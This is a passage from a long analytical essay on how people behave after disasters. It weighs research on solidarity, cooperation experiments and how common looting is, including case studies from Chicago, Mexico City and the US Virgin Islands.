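The American writer Rebecca Solnit brought Fritz's ideas to a wide readership in *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009). Her main cases are the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, the Halifax explosion, the Mexico City earthquake, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. In each she finds strangers feeding, sheltering and rescuing one another, often with surprising joy. She takes her general picture from disaster sociologists, including their view that officials who fear disorder do some of the worst harm.

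Solnit, as quoted by Matthewman and Uekusa, says people become "altruistic, communitarian, resourceful, and imaginative" after a disaster. She takes this as a sign that people always want community and purpose, and that ordinary life denies them both. She rejects Hobbes's picture and thinks disasters confirm the anarchist belief that people can manage without institutional authority.

There is some evidence of such a wish. Matthewman and Uekusa cite a Sky News report from April 2020 that only 9 per cent of Britons wanted life to return to "normal" after the COVID-19 lockdown. But people may say this a few weeks into an emergency and feel differently a year later. They may also have been thinking of things other than community, such as cleaner air or less commuting.

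Mexico City only partly fits Solnit's argument that survivors discover they can do without a government. Residents did organise themselves, and Global Voices' *A Devastating Earthquake in 1985 Gave Rise to an ‘Awakening’* (2015) describes them as taking the city into their own hands. But many also wanted more from the state. *Waking from the Dream* describes volunteers who worked ten or twelve hours without food or rest, and residents who marched with placards asking the president to help their trapped relatives. The marchers were angry that the government was doing too little.

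Critics also accuse Solnit of choosing hopeful cases. According to a passage quoted in *The future's not what it used to be* (Carrigan, 2023), the communities she describes do exist, but only where people already had habits of mutual help and did not hate one another, and people fall apart where lives were already fragile.

The Chicago heatwave of 1995 gives this objection some support. Matthewman and Uekusa summarise the sociologist Eric Klinenberg's comparison of two adjacent neighbourhoods that were similar in many respects. The death rate in North Lawndale, where 96 per cent of residents were African American, was ten times that in South Lawndale, where 85 per cent were Latino. North Lawndale had lost its industry, many of its shops and much of its population, and drug dealers used its empty lots. Many residents could not afford air conditioning and were afraid to go out, so they stayed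 in hot rooms. In South Lawndale the streets were busy, and older people could walk to air-conditioned shops where others would notice if they were ill.

In North Lawndale, distrust kept people at home, much as Hobbes says it keeps them from farming and trading. But the distrust had built up over decades under a working government, and the heatwave only made it deadlier. Two neighbourhoods are also too few to show how much of the difference between them was due to distrust. Still, the case counts against the view that disasters create solidarity wherever they strike.

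Solnit writes at length about racist violence after Katrina, so the charge that she passes over unequal suffering is only partly fair. A stronger objection is that her best evidence covers only a few days or weeks.

### How the help fades

Passerini (2000), in *Disasters as agents of social change in recovery and reconstruction*, calls early solidarity fragile and short-lived, and cites research in which people took on new helping roles and soon gave them up. Radicals who hope to build on this solidarity see the same problem, and Commune's *The Uses of Disaster* asks how "mini-paradises in hell" could last.

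The psychologists Krzysztof Kaniasty and Fran Norris studied how support rises and then declines. A lot of help arrives soon after a disaster, but victims need it for months or years. The friends and relatives they would normally turn to may have their own losses, move away, or get tired. Kaniasty and Norris had interviewed older people in Kentucky before floods struck there, so they had a baseline, which disaster researchers usually lack. They found that people felt less supported after the floods than before, and that this accounted for part of the harm to their mental health.

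Hospitality often fades too. Researchers who studied the Dutch floods of 1953 observed that relatives and friends readily take in evacuees but soon become less welcoming. Mexico City was an exception. After the earthquake, about two million residents temporarily left their homes, mostly to stay with relatives, and Quarantelli found little dissatisfaction among guests or hosts. A second survey, of 749 residents a year after the earthquake, did not show the widespread blame that earlier research had led him to expect. He suggested that a chronic housing shortage had accustomed families to taking in relatives, and that Mexican culture might discourage blaming officials. One party had ruled Mexico for more than half a century, so some respondents may also have been careful about what they told interviewers.

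Even at its height, help does not reach everyone equally. After Hurricane Hugo in 1989, Kaniasty and Norris found that people with greater losses generally received more help, but that Black and less educated victims received less than others who had lost as much. Public sympathy also affects who gets help. Matthewman and Uekusa describe how favourable attention brought outside support to Vietnamese Catholics in New Orleans after Katrina and to Filipina residents of north-eastern Japan after the 2011 tsunami. By contrast, news outlets called the mostly Black people displaced from New Orleans "refugees", as if they were foreigners.

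In these cases, help faded as services and government offices came back, whereas Hobbes predicts conflict when government is absent. Most survivors returned to their ordinary concerns without turning on one another. Solidarity sometimes revives. Matthewman and Uekusa cite research by Atsumi on survivors who sent money and volunteers to people struck by later disasters.

### Corrosive communities

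After some disasters, solidarity hardly appears. The American sociologist William Freudenburg used the term "corrosive community" for places where blame and long lawsuits weaken social ties after a toxic spill or similar technological disaster. Auf der Heide, who finds that unity usually prevails after disasters, lists chronic contamination as a possible exception.

Nearly everything Fritz relied on is missing in these cases. People often cannot see or smell a poison, and it may take years to confirm that they were exposed, so neighbours can disagree about whether there is any danger. The danger has no clear end after which everyone can start to rebuild. Someone may be to blame, but the chain of causes is hard to prove, and legal cases can last for years. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the main lawsuit lasted until 2008. Residents may also feel that the agencies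 meant to protect them have failed, which Freudenburg called "recreancy".

This lasting distrust is closer to what Hobbes describes than anything in the first days after an earthquake, but the people involved mostly fight through lawyers and rely on a state to enforce court rulings.

Some disaster researchers doubt that natural and technological disasters produce different behaviour, and many events are both. The 2011 earthquake in Japan caused a tsunami that flooded a nuclear power plant and led to a meltdown. Matthewman and Uekusa also point to contaminated communities that coped well because their residents were motivated and organised. Uncertainty and blame probably divide communities more than the technology does. If so, a flood could also divide a town whose residents blamed someone for neglecting the levees.

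## Why do people in disasters cooperate?

Researchers have three main explanations for why people help one another in disasters. Groups may work out new rules on the spot, a common danger may make strangers feel like one group, or people may keep acting on the ties they already had. The explanations overlap, but they differ about who gets help.

### Emergent norms

The American sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian developed emergent norm theory in the 1950s to explain how crowds behave. In the theory, people face a situation that their ordinary rules do not cover, such as being on a smoky staircase with hundreds of others. They look around and ask one another what is going on. Someone suggests a course of action, or just starts on it, and a few others follow. Soon this becomes an emergent norm, which means that the group treats it as the proper thing to do and rebukes anyone who does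 otherwise.

Connell's *Collective Behavior In the September 11, 2001 Evacuation* finds such norms in how people used the World Trade Center's stairwells and in the help they gave there. Some of these norms may have existed before the attack, however. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Strength of a City*, the towers' tenants had learned from the 1993 bombing and had planned and trained for an evacuation.

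Vigo, Aguirre and Wenger (1998) tested the theory with a survey of 415 people who worked in the complex when it was bombed in 1993. As the theory predicts, group size and existing relationships affected when people began to leave. But the effect of relationships also fits the view that existing relationships matter more than new rules. Christiansen (2019) reports that critics think the theory gives too little weight to existing relationships and power.

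If the theory is right, the group helps whoever the new rule covers, which can include strangers. It may not help people who are elsewhere when the rule forms, or people whom its most influential members disregard. The group could just as well agree on an unkind rule, such as keeping outsiders off its street.

### A shared identity

Psychologists put more weight on how survivors see themselves. Drury used this to explain why strangers helped each other on the bombed London trains. *Are we in this together*, a paper on emergency coordination, describes how a physical crowd becomes a psychological one. At first, people just happen to be in the same place. Then a threat to all of them gives them a sense of common fate, and they start to think of themselves as "us". This new identity overrides the ones that would normally separate them. They come to care what happens to each other and to expect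 each other's help.

Drury and colleagues interviewed 21 survivors of emergencies. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* reports that most of those who identified strongly with the others in their emergency said they had helped someone, but only a minority of the rest said so. This result is only suggestive because the sample is so small.

A survey of 1,240 survivors of the 2010 earthquake and tsunami in Chile is better evidence. People who were more exposed to the disaster had a stronger sense of common fate, which predicted identification with other survivors but did not directly predict help. Those who identified more with other survivors tended to give more emotional support. They were also more likely to expect others to help, and that expectation predicted practical work for the community. However, the researchers collected the data in a single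 survey after the event, so some respondents may have come to identify with other survivors because they had worked together.

This explanation predicts that people will help any stranger who seems to face the same danger, and will give less help to anyone who does not. *Inequalities and identity processes in crises*, a set of recommendations for the COVID-19 pandemic, points out that most of the research covers emergencies in which the threat was equal for everyone. When people believe a disaster is hitting them harder because of who they are, their older identity can become important to them again.

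### Existing ties

The simplest explanation is that most relationships survive the disaster. Parents keep looking after their children, and nurses keep caring for their patients. Mawson argues that people under threat seek out those they know, so we should expect them to help family and friends first and familiar neighbours next. This fits the searches for companions in the nightclub fires and the rescues in Italian villages, but it does little to explain why strangers help each other.

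This explanation also predicts that people who live alone, newcomers and tourists will do badly. Access to relief supplies can depend on kinship too. *Targeting of Cyclone Relief within the Village*, a study of Fiji, found that food aid went first to kin groups according to their total losses, and that members then shared it. While aid was scarce, households with damaged homes and heavier crop losses received less of their group's share, perhaps because relatives were helping them in other ways. *How is disaster aid allocated within poor villages*, also on Fiji, found that social standing matters as well, since elites can dominate the distribution.

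What survivors see in the first days may affect whether they form one large group or many small ones. Steimanis and Vollan (2022), in *Prosociality as response to slow- and fast-onset climate hazards*, suggest that if survivors mostly see selfish behaviour and turn to relatives and friends, they may form several separate groups. These groups might then favour their own members at the expense of others.

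### Hobbes's distrust as a game

A game with invented numbers illustrates why the same people might cooperate in one crisis and fight in another. Two survivors each choose whether to share their supplies and labour or to seize what the other has. Neither knows what the other will do. The table gives one survivor's payoffs.

| | The other shares | The other seizes |
|---|---|---|
| This survivor shares | 4 | 0 |
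| This survivor seizes | 3 | 2 |

Nobody in this game prefers a fight, because sharing with a sharer brings 4 and robbing one brings only 3. But sharing with someone who seizes brings 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other survivor shares. Sharing then brings 4*p* on average, while seizing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Sharing is the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3. A survivor who thinks the chance is one half will therefore seize, which is what Hobbes called "anticipation". If the other reasons the same way, they both end up with 2 instead of 4.

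Suppose the disaster makes joint work more valuable, because one person cannot lift a concrete slab but two can. If mutual sharing brings 6 and nothing else changes, sharing is at least as good as not sharing when 6*p* is at least *p* + 2, so the threshold falls to 2/5. The survivor who thought the chance was one half will now share.

The model can include policing as an expected penalty for seizing. With the original payoffs, a penalty of 1 point lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/3. If an earthquake removes this penalty but raises the value of joint work to 6, the threshold rises only to 2/5. A police strike removes the penalty without creating rescue work, so the threshold returns to 2/3.

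Trust does not help in some situations. If a person gets 5 by robbing someone who shares but 4 when both share, seizing brings more whatever the other person does. The last seat in a lifeboat is an example, because two people gain nothing by agreeing to share it. Sharing then requires something outside the game, such as punishment, the prospect of meeting again, or concern for the other person.

All three explanations for cooperation involve what people expect of others. A new norm lets people predict what others are likely to do. A shared identity makes them expect help, and may also make them value the other person's gain. People with existing ties know how the others have behaved before and will have to face them afterwards. The Chilean survey is consistent with this, since survivors who expected support were more likely to join in practical work.

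In these examples, the outcome depends on people's beliefs and the gains from working together, not on anyone becoming kinder or crueller. Good conduct after an earthquake is therefore only limited evidence of how the same people would behave once the digging was over and supplies were still short. But the game also assumes that people care only about their own payoffs, which experiments can test.

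### Experiments after disasters

Many of these experiments use a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to someone who has no say. The recipient is usually anonymous, so the giver has little to gain from generosity.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Unshakable Humanity* describes a study of giving that was under way in Sichuan, China, when an earthquake killed some 87,000 people in 2008. The researchers had tested 30 six-year-olds and 30 nine-year-olds at two rural schools. Each child picked 10 favourite stickers and could put some in a sealed envelope for a classmate who had none. A month after the earthquake, the researchers could not find many of these children, so they repeated the test with 60 others from the same schools.

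Before the earthquake, six-year-olds and nine-year-olds gave one or two stickers on average. Afterwards the nine-year-olds gave about four and the six-year-olds about half a sticker, according to Time's *How Disasters and Trauma Can Affect Children's Empathy*. The University of Toronto's *Disasters can prompt older children to be more giving* (2013) reports that giving among six-year-olds fell by a third, which is less than Time's figures imply. *Experiencing a Natural Disaster Alters Children's Altruistic Giving* (Li, Li, Decety and colleagues, 2013) reports that three years later, giving had returned to its earlier level in both age groups. The size of the change is uncertain because each age group had about 30 children, and different children were tested each time.

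A follow-up with about 250 children suggests that seeing other people's suffering was enough to make the older children more generous. Nine-year-olds who looked at photographs of earthquake damage gave more than those who saw neutral pictures, even if they came from places the earthquake had spared.

In *Property Damage and Exposure to Other People in Distress*, Vardy and Atkinson (2019) used a stronger design, testing the same 164 people in the Pacific island state of Vanuatu before and after Cyclone Pam in 2015. Participants played four versions of the dictator game. After the cyclone, they were generally less generous to both their own group and outsiders, and they favoured their own group more when dividing money between the two. People with more property damage gave less and favoured their own group more. People who had seen others in distress gave more, including to outsiders.

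For *Understanding post disaster prosociality*, Pancotto, Giardini and Righi (2024) ran games with 252 people in seven Italian municipalities, some inside and some outside the official zones of the 2012 and 2016 earthquakes. In the main game, each player had 40 points and could put some into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. People inside the zones contributed 25.55 points on average and people outside 25.34, a negligible difference. Pancotto and colleagues call it significant, but their test compares how often people chose each amount, not the averages.

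People whose own homes had suffered serious damage contributed 31.05 points, compared with 24.91 for the rest. This gap is much larger, but it is based on 19 people and falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. How deeply rooted people were in their region made no difference. This is only weak evidence against the existing-ties explanation, because that explanation concerns help for people one knows, and the players were anonymous to one another.

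### Why the results differ

Losing property and seeing others suffer seem to affect people differently, and most disasters cause both. Hoenow, Karki and Burger (2025), in *Natural Disaster Experience Does Not Affect Environmental Attitudes or Prosociality*, surveyed 6,285 Germans eight months after the floods of 2021. In a dictator game, respondents from exposed regions gave about 5.2 tokens out of 10, almost exactly as much as everyone else. But people in flooded places whose own households had escaped damage reported larger charitable donations for the year, averaging €436 against €312 among unaffected respondents. Those with damage averaged €272, though there were only 70 of them and their difference from unaffected respondents could easily be due to chance. Someone with a wrecked house also needs the money more, so a smaller donation would not necessarily show less concern for others.

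In the Italian study, by contrast, people with damaged homes gave more. Pancotto and colleagues note that they ran their games one to three years or more after the earthquakes, while the Vanuatu researchers returned after only four months, and that the cyclone disrupted daily life far more. The Italian government also paid for rebuilding inside the zones. Selection may also matter, because many people with ruined homes had left, and those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the area.

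The severity of the shock could explain part of the pattern. *Heterogenous effects of the Great East Japan earthquake on prosociality* cites a claim by Castillo and Carter that small shocks make people more helpful and large ones less so. Companies may react similarly. *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* describes research in which local firms gave more to charity after small disasters and less after major ones. If this holds generally, findings from moderate disasters will overstate how generous people would be in a catastrophe.

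Outside help seems to matter too. Hoenow and colleagues note that several studies link receiving aid to greater generosity or trust. *Global Evidence of the Impacts of Natural Disasters on Economic Preferences* (Constantino, d'Adda and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 countries and found that recent exposure to disasters made people less prosocial on average, especially where safety nets were poor or social cohesion was low. Greater exposure over a lifetime may instead increase trust.

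Expectations could help such changes persist. In *Calamity, Aid and Indirect Reciprocity*, Becchetti, Castriota and Conzo studied people with small loans in Sri Lanka seven years after the 2004 tsunami. Those who had suffered damage gave less in dictator games and expected to receive less. In the sharing game, lower expectations would make people more likely to seize. In the Philippines, by contrast, Steimanis and Vollan found that recalling Typhoon Haiyan three years later made people more generous. They asked 378 people in 14 villages how much they would give a friend or an unidentified fellow villager who lost everything in a lottery. Recalling the storm increased giving whether people remembered help or conflict, and it did not make them favour their friends more. But every village had been in the storm's path, so the experiment measured the effect of remembering the storm, not of living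 through it.

None of these experiments took place during an emergency. *Patterns of cooperation during collective emergencies in the help-or-escape social dilemma* (2016) points out that research on cooperation supports opposing predictions for emergencies, since time pressure may make people more helpful while other pressures may make them less so.

The Italian game challenges the assumption that people care only about their own payoffs. Each point in the common pot returned less than a point to the person who put it there, so a purely selfish player would have contributed nothing. Yet people gave up more than 60 per cent of their points, both inside and outside the earthquake zones. Cooperation in a disaster may therefore come from a willingness that people already have. The stakes were low, though. All 40 points were worth €1.60, and sharing scarce food with a stranger would be a much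 greater sacrifice.

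## How common is looting after disasters?

Most disaster researchers think looting is uncommon after disasters, and Tierney calls it "extremely rare". The Hobbesian model implies the opposite, that theft should become widespread once nobody is guarding the shops. The usual argument for the researchers' view starts by comparing disasters with riots, where looting is common.

### Riots and disasters

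Crowds looted shops in many American cities during the 1960s. In Detroit, police and soldiers arrested more than 7,000 people during a few days of rioting in July 1967, many of them for looting. Quarantelli and Dynes wrote about both these riots and disasters, and concluded that looting in riots was quite different from looting in disasters.

*Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1994) contrasts looting in riots with looting after disasters. In riots, local people loot in groups and in full view, choose their targets, and have support in their community. The few people who loot after a disaster are mostly outsiders who see an opportunity and act alone and in private, and residents strongly condemn them.

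Quarantelli and Dynes explained riot looting as a temporary, local redefinition of property rights, an idea van Brown (2019) describes in *Conflict or consensus?* before criticising their contrast. In this view, a property right is a shared understanding about who may decide what happens to something valuable, so a shopkeeper's right to the stock depends on other people recognising it. During a riot, many residents of a district stop recognising it for a few days because they are angry about how society treats them. Neighbours can then carry off televisions together in daylight without feeling like thieves.

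People also relax property rights after a disaster, but they do so to save lives. Rescuers break into locked buildings to look for survivors, and Quarantelli notes that neither the police nor the public regards this as a crime. Residents still condemn anyone who takes other people's property for gain.

Looting in riots is widespread, but the looters cooperate with one another and rely on their neighbours' approval, so it looks more like a conflict between groups than a war of all against all.

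The contrast between riots and disasters may be overstated. Van Brown argues that some looting after disasters also expresses anger at inequality, and that a hurricane can set it off much as a case of police brutality can. The evidence is that places with looting after disasters have had high poverty, high unemployment and low literacy, like some cities that have had riots, such as Baltimore. But poor people may also take things because they need them or because nobody is watching, and the article reports no interviews with looters that would establish their motives. It also compares only places where looting happened, so it cannot show whether equally poor places have had disasters without looting.

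A better objection is that solidarity after a disaster may not extend to the people who already had most reason to be angry. Quarantelli himself accepted that looting on St Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989 followed the riot pattern, though he thought this required an extremely unusual combination of circumstances.

### Many stories, few confirmed thefts

Surveys typically find that 70 to 90 per cent of people in a stricken area have heard stories of looting, according to Quarantelli. Police officials may believe the stories even when their own officers have reported nothing. Yet in a typical disaster, Quarantelli writes, there is often no looting at all during the emergency period. When looting does happen, the goods are usually of little value, and many are souvenirs taken by sightseers. Occasionally the thieves belong to security forces sent in from elsewhere to prevent looting.

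The best early evidence comes from White County, Arkansas, where a tornado in 1952 left about 1,000 of one town's 1,200 residents homeless. Quarantelli and Dynes report that the National Opinion Research Center questioned a random sample of people in the town and the damaged areas around it. Of those questioned, 58 per cent had heard that looters had stolen from others, but only 9 per cent thought that looters had taken anything from their own household. A third of that 9 per cent weren't sure, because the wind might have blown the missing things away or buried them. The researchers could confirm the theft of only two major items, a cash register and a piano.

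These figures show that stories of looting were far more common than actual losses, but not that theft was negligible. About 6 per cent of the people questioned felt sure that looters had robbed their household, which would be a lot of theft for a small town in a short time, even if most of the goods were worth little. Some of these people were probably mistaken. After the Dutch floods of 1953, the police could not confirm any of the many reports of looting, and a number of people later found the things they had reported stolen.

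Auf der Heide lists American disasters in which looting was rare even though it would have been easy. A tornado in Waco, Texas, in 1953 scattered the contents of jewellers' windows over the pavement, but the police reported little looting. After the 1995 bombing in Oklahoma City, staff fled nearby banks and left money on the counters, but nobody took any. There were a few dozen cases of looting across the San Francisco Bay Area after the 1989 earthquake, mostly in places where crime was already high.

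Burglary can become less common after a disaster without being rare. In September 1965, when Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans, people reported 425 burglaries to the city's police. That was 31 per cent fewer than the 617 reported in September 1964, but still about 14 a day. The police figures do not show how many of the 425 were looting.

Auf der Heide complains that when nobody loots, people often credit extra security instead of concluding that looting is uncommon anyway. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because, according to Quarantelli, security forces almost always send extra personnel to prevent looting. Most of the evidence therefore comes from places with more guards than usual, where Hobbes would expect little theft. So these cases are stronger evidence against the thin veneer idea than against his argument.

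Quarantelli also limited his claim to the emergency period in Western industrial societies. False damage claims, people illegally obtaining relief supplies and fraud by repair contractors who never do the work can occur on a large scale, but he placed these in the recovery period. He also knew of a few disasters in developing countries where theft was common because it was already common in everyday life, and he thought the same could happen in the United States.

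### The Virgin Islands in 2017

Hurricanes Irma and Maria hit the US Virgin Islands about two weeks apart in September 2017. Help was slow to arrive, and it took two to three months to restore electricity and essential health services. American news outlets reported widespread looting, with headlines about "looters armed with machetes". Residents went without normal services for much longer than after most American disasters, so the islands are a harder test of whether looting is rare after disasters.

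Louis-Charles, Aguirre and Kitnurse went to the islands two months after Maria and interviewed 68 people: members of 30 households, 20 business owners, 15 police officers and 3 senior officials. A third of the households believed there had been looting. But none of the 30 had been burgled or knew of a neighbour who had suffered any theft, and many described neighbours helping one another. Those who believed there had been looting said it had happened after Hugo in 1989 and Marilyn in 1995. They were reasoning from past experience, so their belief was more sensible than the term "disaster myth" suggests.

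Thirty households are too few to show that burglary was rare. Even if the researchers had chosen them at random, finding no victims among them would be compatible with a burglary rate of up to about 9 per cent. The households also knew about their neighbours, which makes such a high rate less likely, though people from the same street would all have known about the same few homes.

The police officers said they did not know of any burgled homes or looted businesses, but police records show 4 per cent more burglaries than in the year before the hurricanes. The number rose steeply in the four months after the storms and then fell sharply over the next four. Louis-Charles and colleagues think people were probably taking what they needed to survive until aid arrived. They may be right, but burglary totals do not include what people took. Thieves taking advantage of dark streets and empty buildings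 could have produced the same pattern, because lighting, alarms and ordinary policing also returned as the islands recovered.

Local reporting also conflicts with what the officers said. The day after Maria passed, the news site St. Thomas Source reported witnesses' accounts of break-ins at shops and restaurants in three places on St Croix. The businesses included scuba shops and tourist boutiques, which don't sell what people need after a hurricane. The police commissioner, Delroy Richards, confirmed thefts or attempted thefts on the Christiansted boardwalk, at one or two shops on Strand Street and at a hardware store. He denied there had been a mob and said "some people took advantage" of an opportunity.

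Richards had also heard of looting in Frederiksted, but had been there and seen no sign of it. The site's reporters thought the rumours were much worse than the reality, but they could not check very well because a curfew kept people away from the shops. One resident who had heard of extensive looting on the boardwalk went to look, but National Guard troops turned him back.

The news reports and the interviews conflict less than they first appear to. The business areas that Louis-Charles and colleagues describe are on St Thomas and St John, not St Croix. A few dozen break-ins in shopping streets could easily have happened without any of 30 households being burgled or knowing a neighbour who had been. On St John, some people told the researchers of significant crime in Coral Bay, but a shopkeeper there said it was only "some kids misbehaving". Many of the business owners on St Thomas credited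 the strict curfew and the early arrival of the National Guard with reducing crime, and police officers also thought these might have helped.

Help and theft can also occur together. Dwyer (2017), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, quotes a resident named Smith who described people using chainsaws and trucks to free others from their houses and bring them food. Smith also spoke of rampant looting and asked for soldiers. Even in a town with many rescuers, a few thieves may frighten everyone.

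Official statements and court records can establish little about how common looting was, as the neighbouring British Virgin Islands show. After Irma, the government there announced "widespread looting" throughout the territory, the newspaper Cayman Compass reported. Virgin Islands News Online's *Alleged looters granted bail* (2017) reports that the police had charged seven people. Three of them pleaded guilty and received 300 hours of community service or a $3,000 fine. The government may have exaggerated, or the police may have caught only a few of the looters, and the number of people charged doesn't show which.

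### What counts as looting?

Auf der Heide notes that observers sometimes mistake friends and relatives salvaging a victim's belongings for looters. A man climbing out of a broken window with a television may be a thief, but he may also be the owner or the owner's brother. People who don't know the residents are especially likely to make this mistake, and after a disaster many of the police, soldiers and reporters come from outside the area.

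People disagree more about whether taking necessities counts as looting. Some researchers use "appropriating" for taking someone else's property for emergency use, perhaps intending to return it, and reserve "looting" for theft. In *Disaster Realities in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*, Barsky, Trainor and Torres (2006) found no agreed line between the two. A police officer estimated that 75 per cent of looters took things they needed to stay alive, while an evacuee believed that 80 per cent took luxuries, but neither had counted. Someone wading through floodwater might need dry shoes, but a second pair might be for a relative or for sale.

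Police officers have to decide for themselves what counts as looting, so arrest figures depend on their judgement. If they ignore people who take water and arrest people who take televisions, the records will understate how much people took and make luxuries look like a larger share of it.

Delayed reports cause further errors. People who have evacuated may not discover a theft until they come home weeks later, after most field researchers have left. One official told Barsky and colleagues that looting increased when the city reopened. Thieves may have come back with the residents, or returning owners may have been reporting older thefts. Counting thefts by report date would place those older thefts in the wrong period.

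Insurance can distort reports too. Ordinary home insurance in the United States usually covers theft but not flooding, so someone whose television was ruined by floodwater has a reason to say that looters took it. Other owners may not report a small theft if the loss is below their deductible or the police are clearly too busy to investigate.

### How rare is rare?

Few researchers have tried to measure looting well enough to overcome these problems. For *Looting and antisocial behavior after disasters*, Sheikhi, Javanbakhtian and Heidari (2025) searched six databases, found 2,467 records and kept only eight articles. The abstract groups the findings under socioeconomic status, social capital, the media and prevention, and gives no estimate of how often looting happens. The small number of articles kept suggests that the evidence is thin, and it shouldn't be read as a sign that looting is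 rare.

A useful estimate would compare the share of unguarded homes and shops that thieves entered in a given period with the usual share for the same area. None of the studies above gives such an estimate. Arrest counts include only people the police caught, and household surveys leave out shops, which are often more tempting targets.

The evidence strongly supports the claim that looting is much rarer than people in the disaster area believe. The Arkansas survey found this from the same people's reports of rumours and their own losses, and the Virgin Islands interviews suggest the same. It also seems safe to say that most residents do not loot in the days after an ordinary disaster in a rich country. If they did, researchers who questioned victims and police would have easily found cases.

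It is much less certain that looting is rare by the standards of everyday crime. Six per cent of households in Arkansas or a four-month rise in burglary in the Virgin Islands would matter a great deal to the victims and the police, although neither is close to general theft. The evidence is weakest on what people would do without the extra police, soldiers and curfews that usually follow a disaster.

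## What set off mass looting in the places where it happened?

According to Reason's *Nightmare in New Orleans*, by 2005 Quarantelli knew of only four American disasters in which crowds had looted openly: the New York blackout of 1977, Hurricane Hugo on St Croix in 1989, Hurricane Andrew around Homestead, Florida, in 1992, and Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans. He must have used a fairly strict definition, because the list leaves out St Thomas, where hundreds of people looted a shopping centre in 1995. The looting on St Croix seemed so unusual to him that he went there three times to work out what had happened.

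### St Croix, 1989

Hugo hit St Croix on the night of 17 September. It wrecked nearly all the homes, ruined the island's only hospital and brought down more than 95 per cent of the power poles. For days, about 55,000 people had almost no contact with the outside world except by amateur radio.

One St. Croix resident told reporters that looters began arriving at grocery shops within hours of the storm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *St. Croix Chaos Subsides as U.S. Troops Arrive*. By Tuesday, hundreds of looters' cars filled the car park of one shopping centre, and witnesses said the police just watched as people broke the windows. Looters took food and clothes, as well as televisions, video recorders and truckloads of washing machines. A senior US Interior Department official said every shop he had seen on the island appeared to have been looted.

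The local authorities had largely stopped protecting property. More than 200 inmates got out of a prison, and the FBI did not know whether they had escaped or guards had released them. Residents said that some members of the Virgin Islands National Guard encouraged looters or joined them. The Guard's commander called such reports unconfirmed, but one of its warrant officers then conceded that some members had been caught looting. *Washington Officials Paint Grim Picture of Chaos That Led to Approval*, in the Los Angeles Times, cited congressional sources who said that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had confirmed looting by local police. Some police and guardsmen fairly clearly took part, but nobody seems to have established how many.

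President George H. W. Bush sent about 1,100 troops, the first federal troops used against rioting since 1968. The territory's governor, Alexander Farrelly, said he had not asked for them. The looting eased after they landed on Thursday, 21 September, partly because there was little left to steal.

The looters were not all poor. The Los Angeles Times' *St. Croix Seeks to Rebuild Battered Image* reports that by the second day they were a broad cross section of the island. Police later charged a former senator, who was also a police captain, with stealing a truckload of building material, and a café owner with taking a competitor's food to sell in his own café.

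Most islanders probably did not loot. The physician Cora Christian, writing in the St. Croix Source, cited a study of the population which found that the overwhelming majority had taken no part. There could still have been a great deal of looting, since even 10 per cent of residents would be 5,500 people.

Violence is harder to assess. Tourists described heavy gunfire, and one said a man had waved a machete in his face. But when the troops landed, reporters could not confirm that the lawlessness had injured anyone. The US attorney on the island, David Nissman, later said that early reports of machete gangs attacking white people were untrue, though there had been some violent crime and racial abuse. A couple from New England saw one looter beat another to get his goods, but said most looters were friendly and were helping one another.

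People did prepare to fight, which by Hobbes's definition was already war. Residents of one block of flats patrolled day and night with golf clubs and chased off a group of looters armed with golf clubs and bats. Hotel guests armed themselves with pipes. A hotel owner walked the street with a rifle, which he later admitted was unloaded. But the patrols also brought neighbours together, and the hotel owner said the neighbours later started a community watch.

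Some of the looting also fits Hobbes's "anticipation". Islanders told reporters they joined in because they feared there would be no food left if they didn't. That fear was reasonable, since no supplies were coming in and the shops were emptying. One resident expected looters to move on to wealthier people's homes once the shops were bare, but the troops arrived before it became clear whether he was right.

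### Quarantelli's explanation

Quarantelli thought a combination of conditions led to the mass looting on St Croix. Wealthy tourists visited an island where most residents were very poor. Petty crime was already common, and the juvenile gangs who started the looting were doing on a larger scale what they normally did. The police were corrupt and ineffective, and many officers joined in. The island was isolated, and the hurricane destroyed most of it. *Maladaptive behaviors in disasters* (Milsten, Kang and Nemeth, 2024) also mentions victims' loss of hope when local officials proved unable to help.

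Race sharpened the division between rich and poor. About 85 per cent of residents were Black, but white people and others who were not Black owned most businesses. The director of the island's chamber of commerce said racial tension over the widening economic gap had existed before the storm.

Hugo also battered Puerto Rico and the Carolinas without setting off mass looting. Quarantelli took this as a sign that social conditions mattered, and he considered catastrophic damage only one of the conditions that mass looting requires. But Hugo did more damage to St Croix than to any other place, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the damage from the effects of poverty and bad policing.

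Quarantelli believed that even on St Croix, helpful behaviour far outweighed the looting. Residents rescued neighbours, took in people who had lost their homes and shared supplies. It is unclear how he compared the two. Still, a FEMA worker who went there soon after Hugo said he never felt threatened, and that islanders often helped him when he got lost.

### St Thomas, 1995

Hurricane Marilyn struck St Thomas on Saturday, 16 September 1995. It destroyed about a quarter of the houses and damaged nearly all the others. On Sunday, hundreds of people looted a waterfront shopping centre in the capital, Charlotte Amalie, with no police in sight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *St. Thomas Reeling From Storm’s Devastation*. Seven military planes brought the first relief supplies the same day.

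The looting therefore began before residents could have known that help would be slow, and help came quickly. *Early Response to Hurricane Marilyn in the U.S. Virgin Islands* (1996) reports that about 500 military personnel, 500 National Guardsmen and 500 federal law enforcement officers were in the territory within a week. The study is based on nearly 50 interviews and conversations during October. It deals mainly with applications for aid, so it contains little about who looted or why.

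On neighbouring St John, residents had cleared the roads themselves by Sunday. "Over here, nobody waits," one of them said. Relief workers on both islands also praised the residents' honesty. However, most of these workers arrived after the shops had been looted, and the people they saw were applying for help.

### New York's three blackouts

New York lost power in 1965, 1977 and 2003. The blackouts themselves did little physical damage, and only the one in 1977 led to mass looting. The other two covered much larger areas, so the size of the blackout does not explain the difference.

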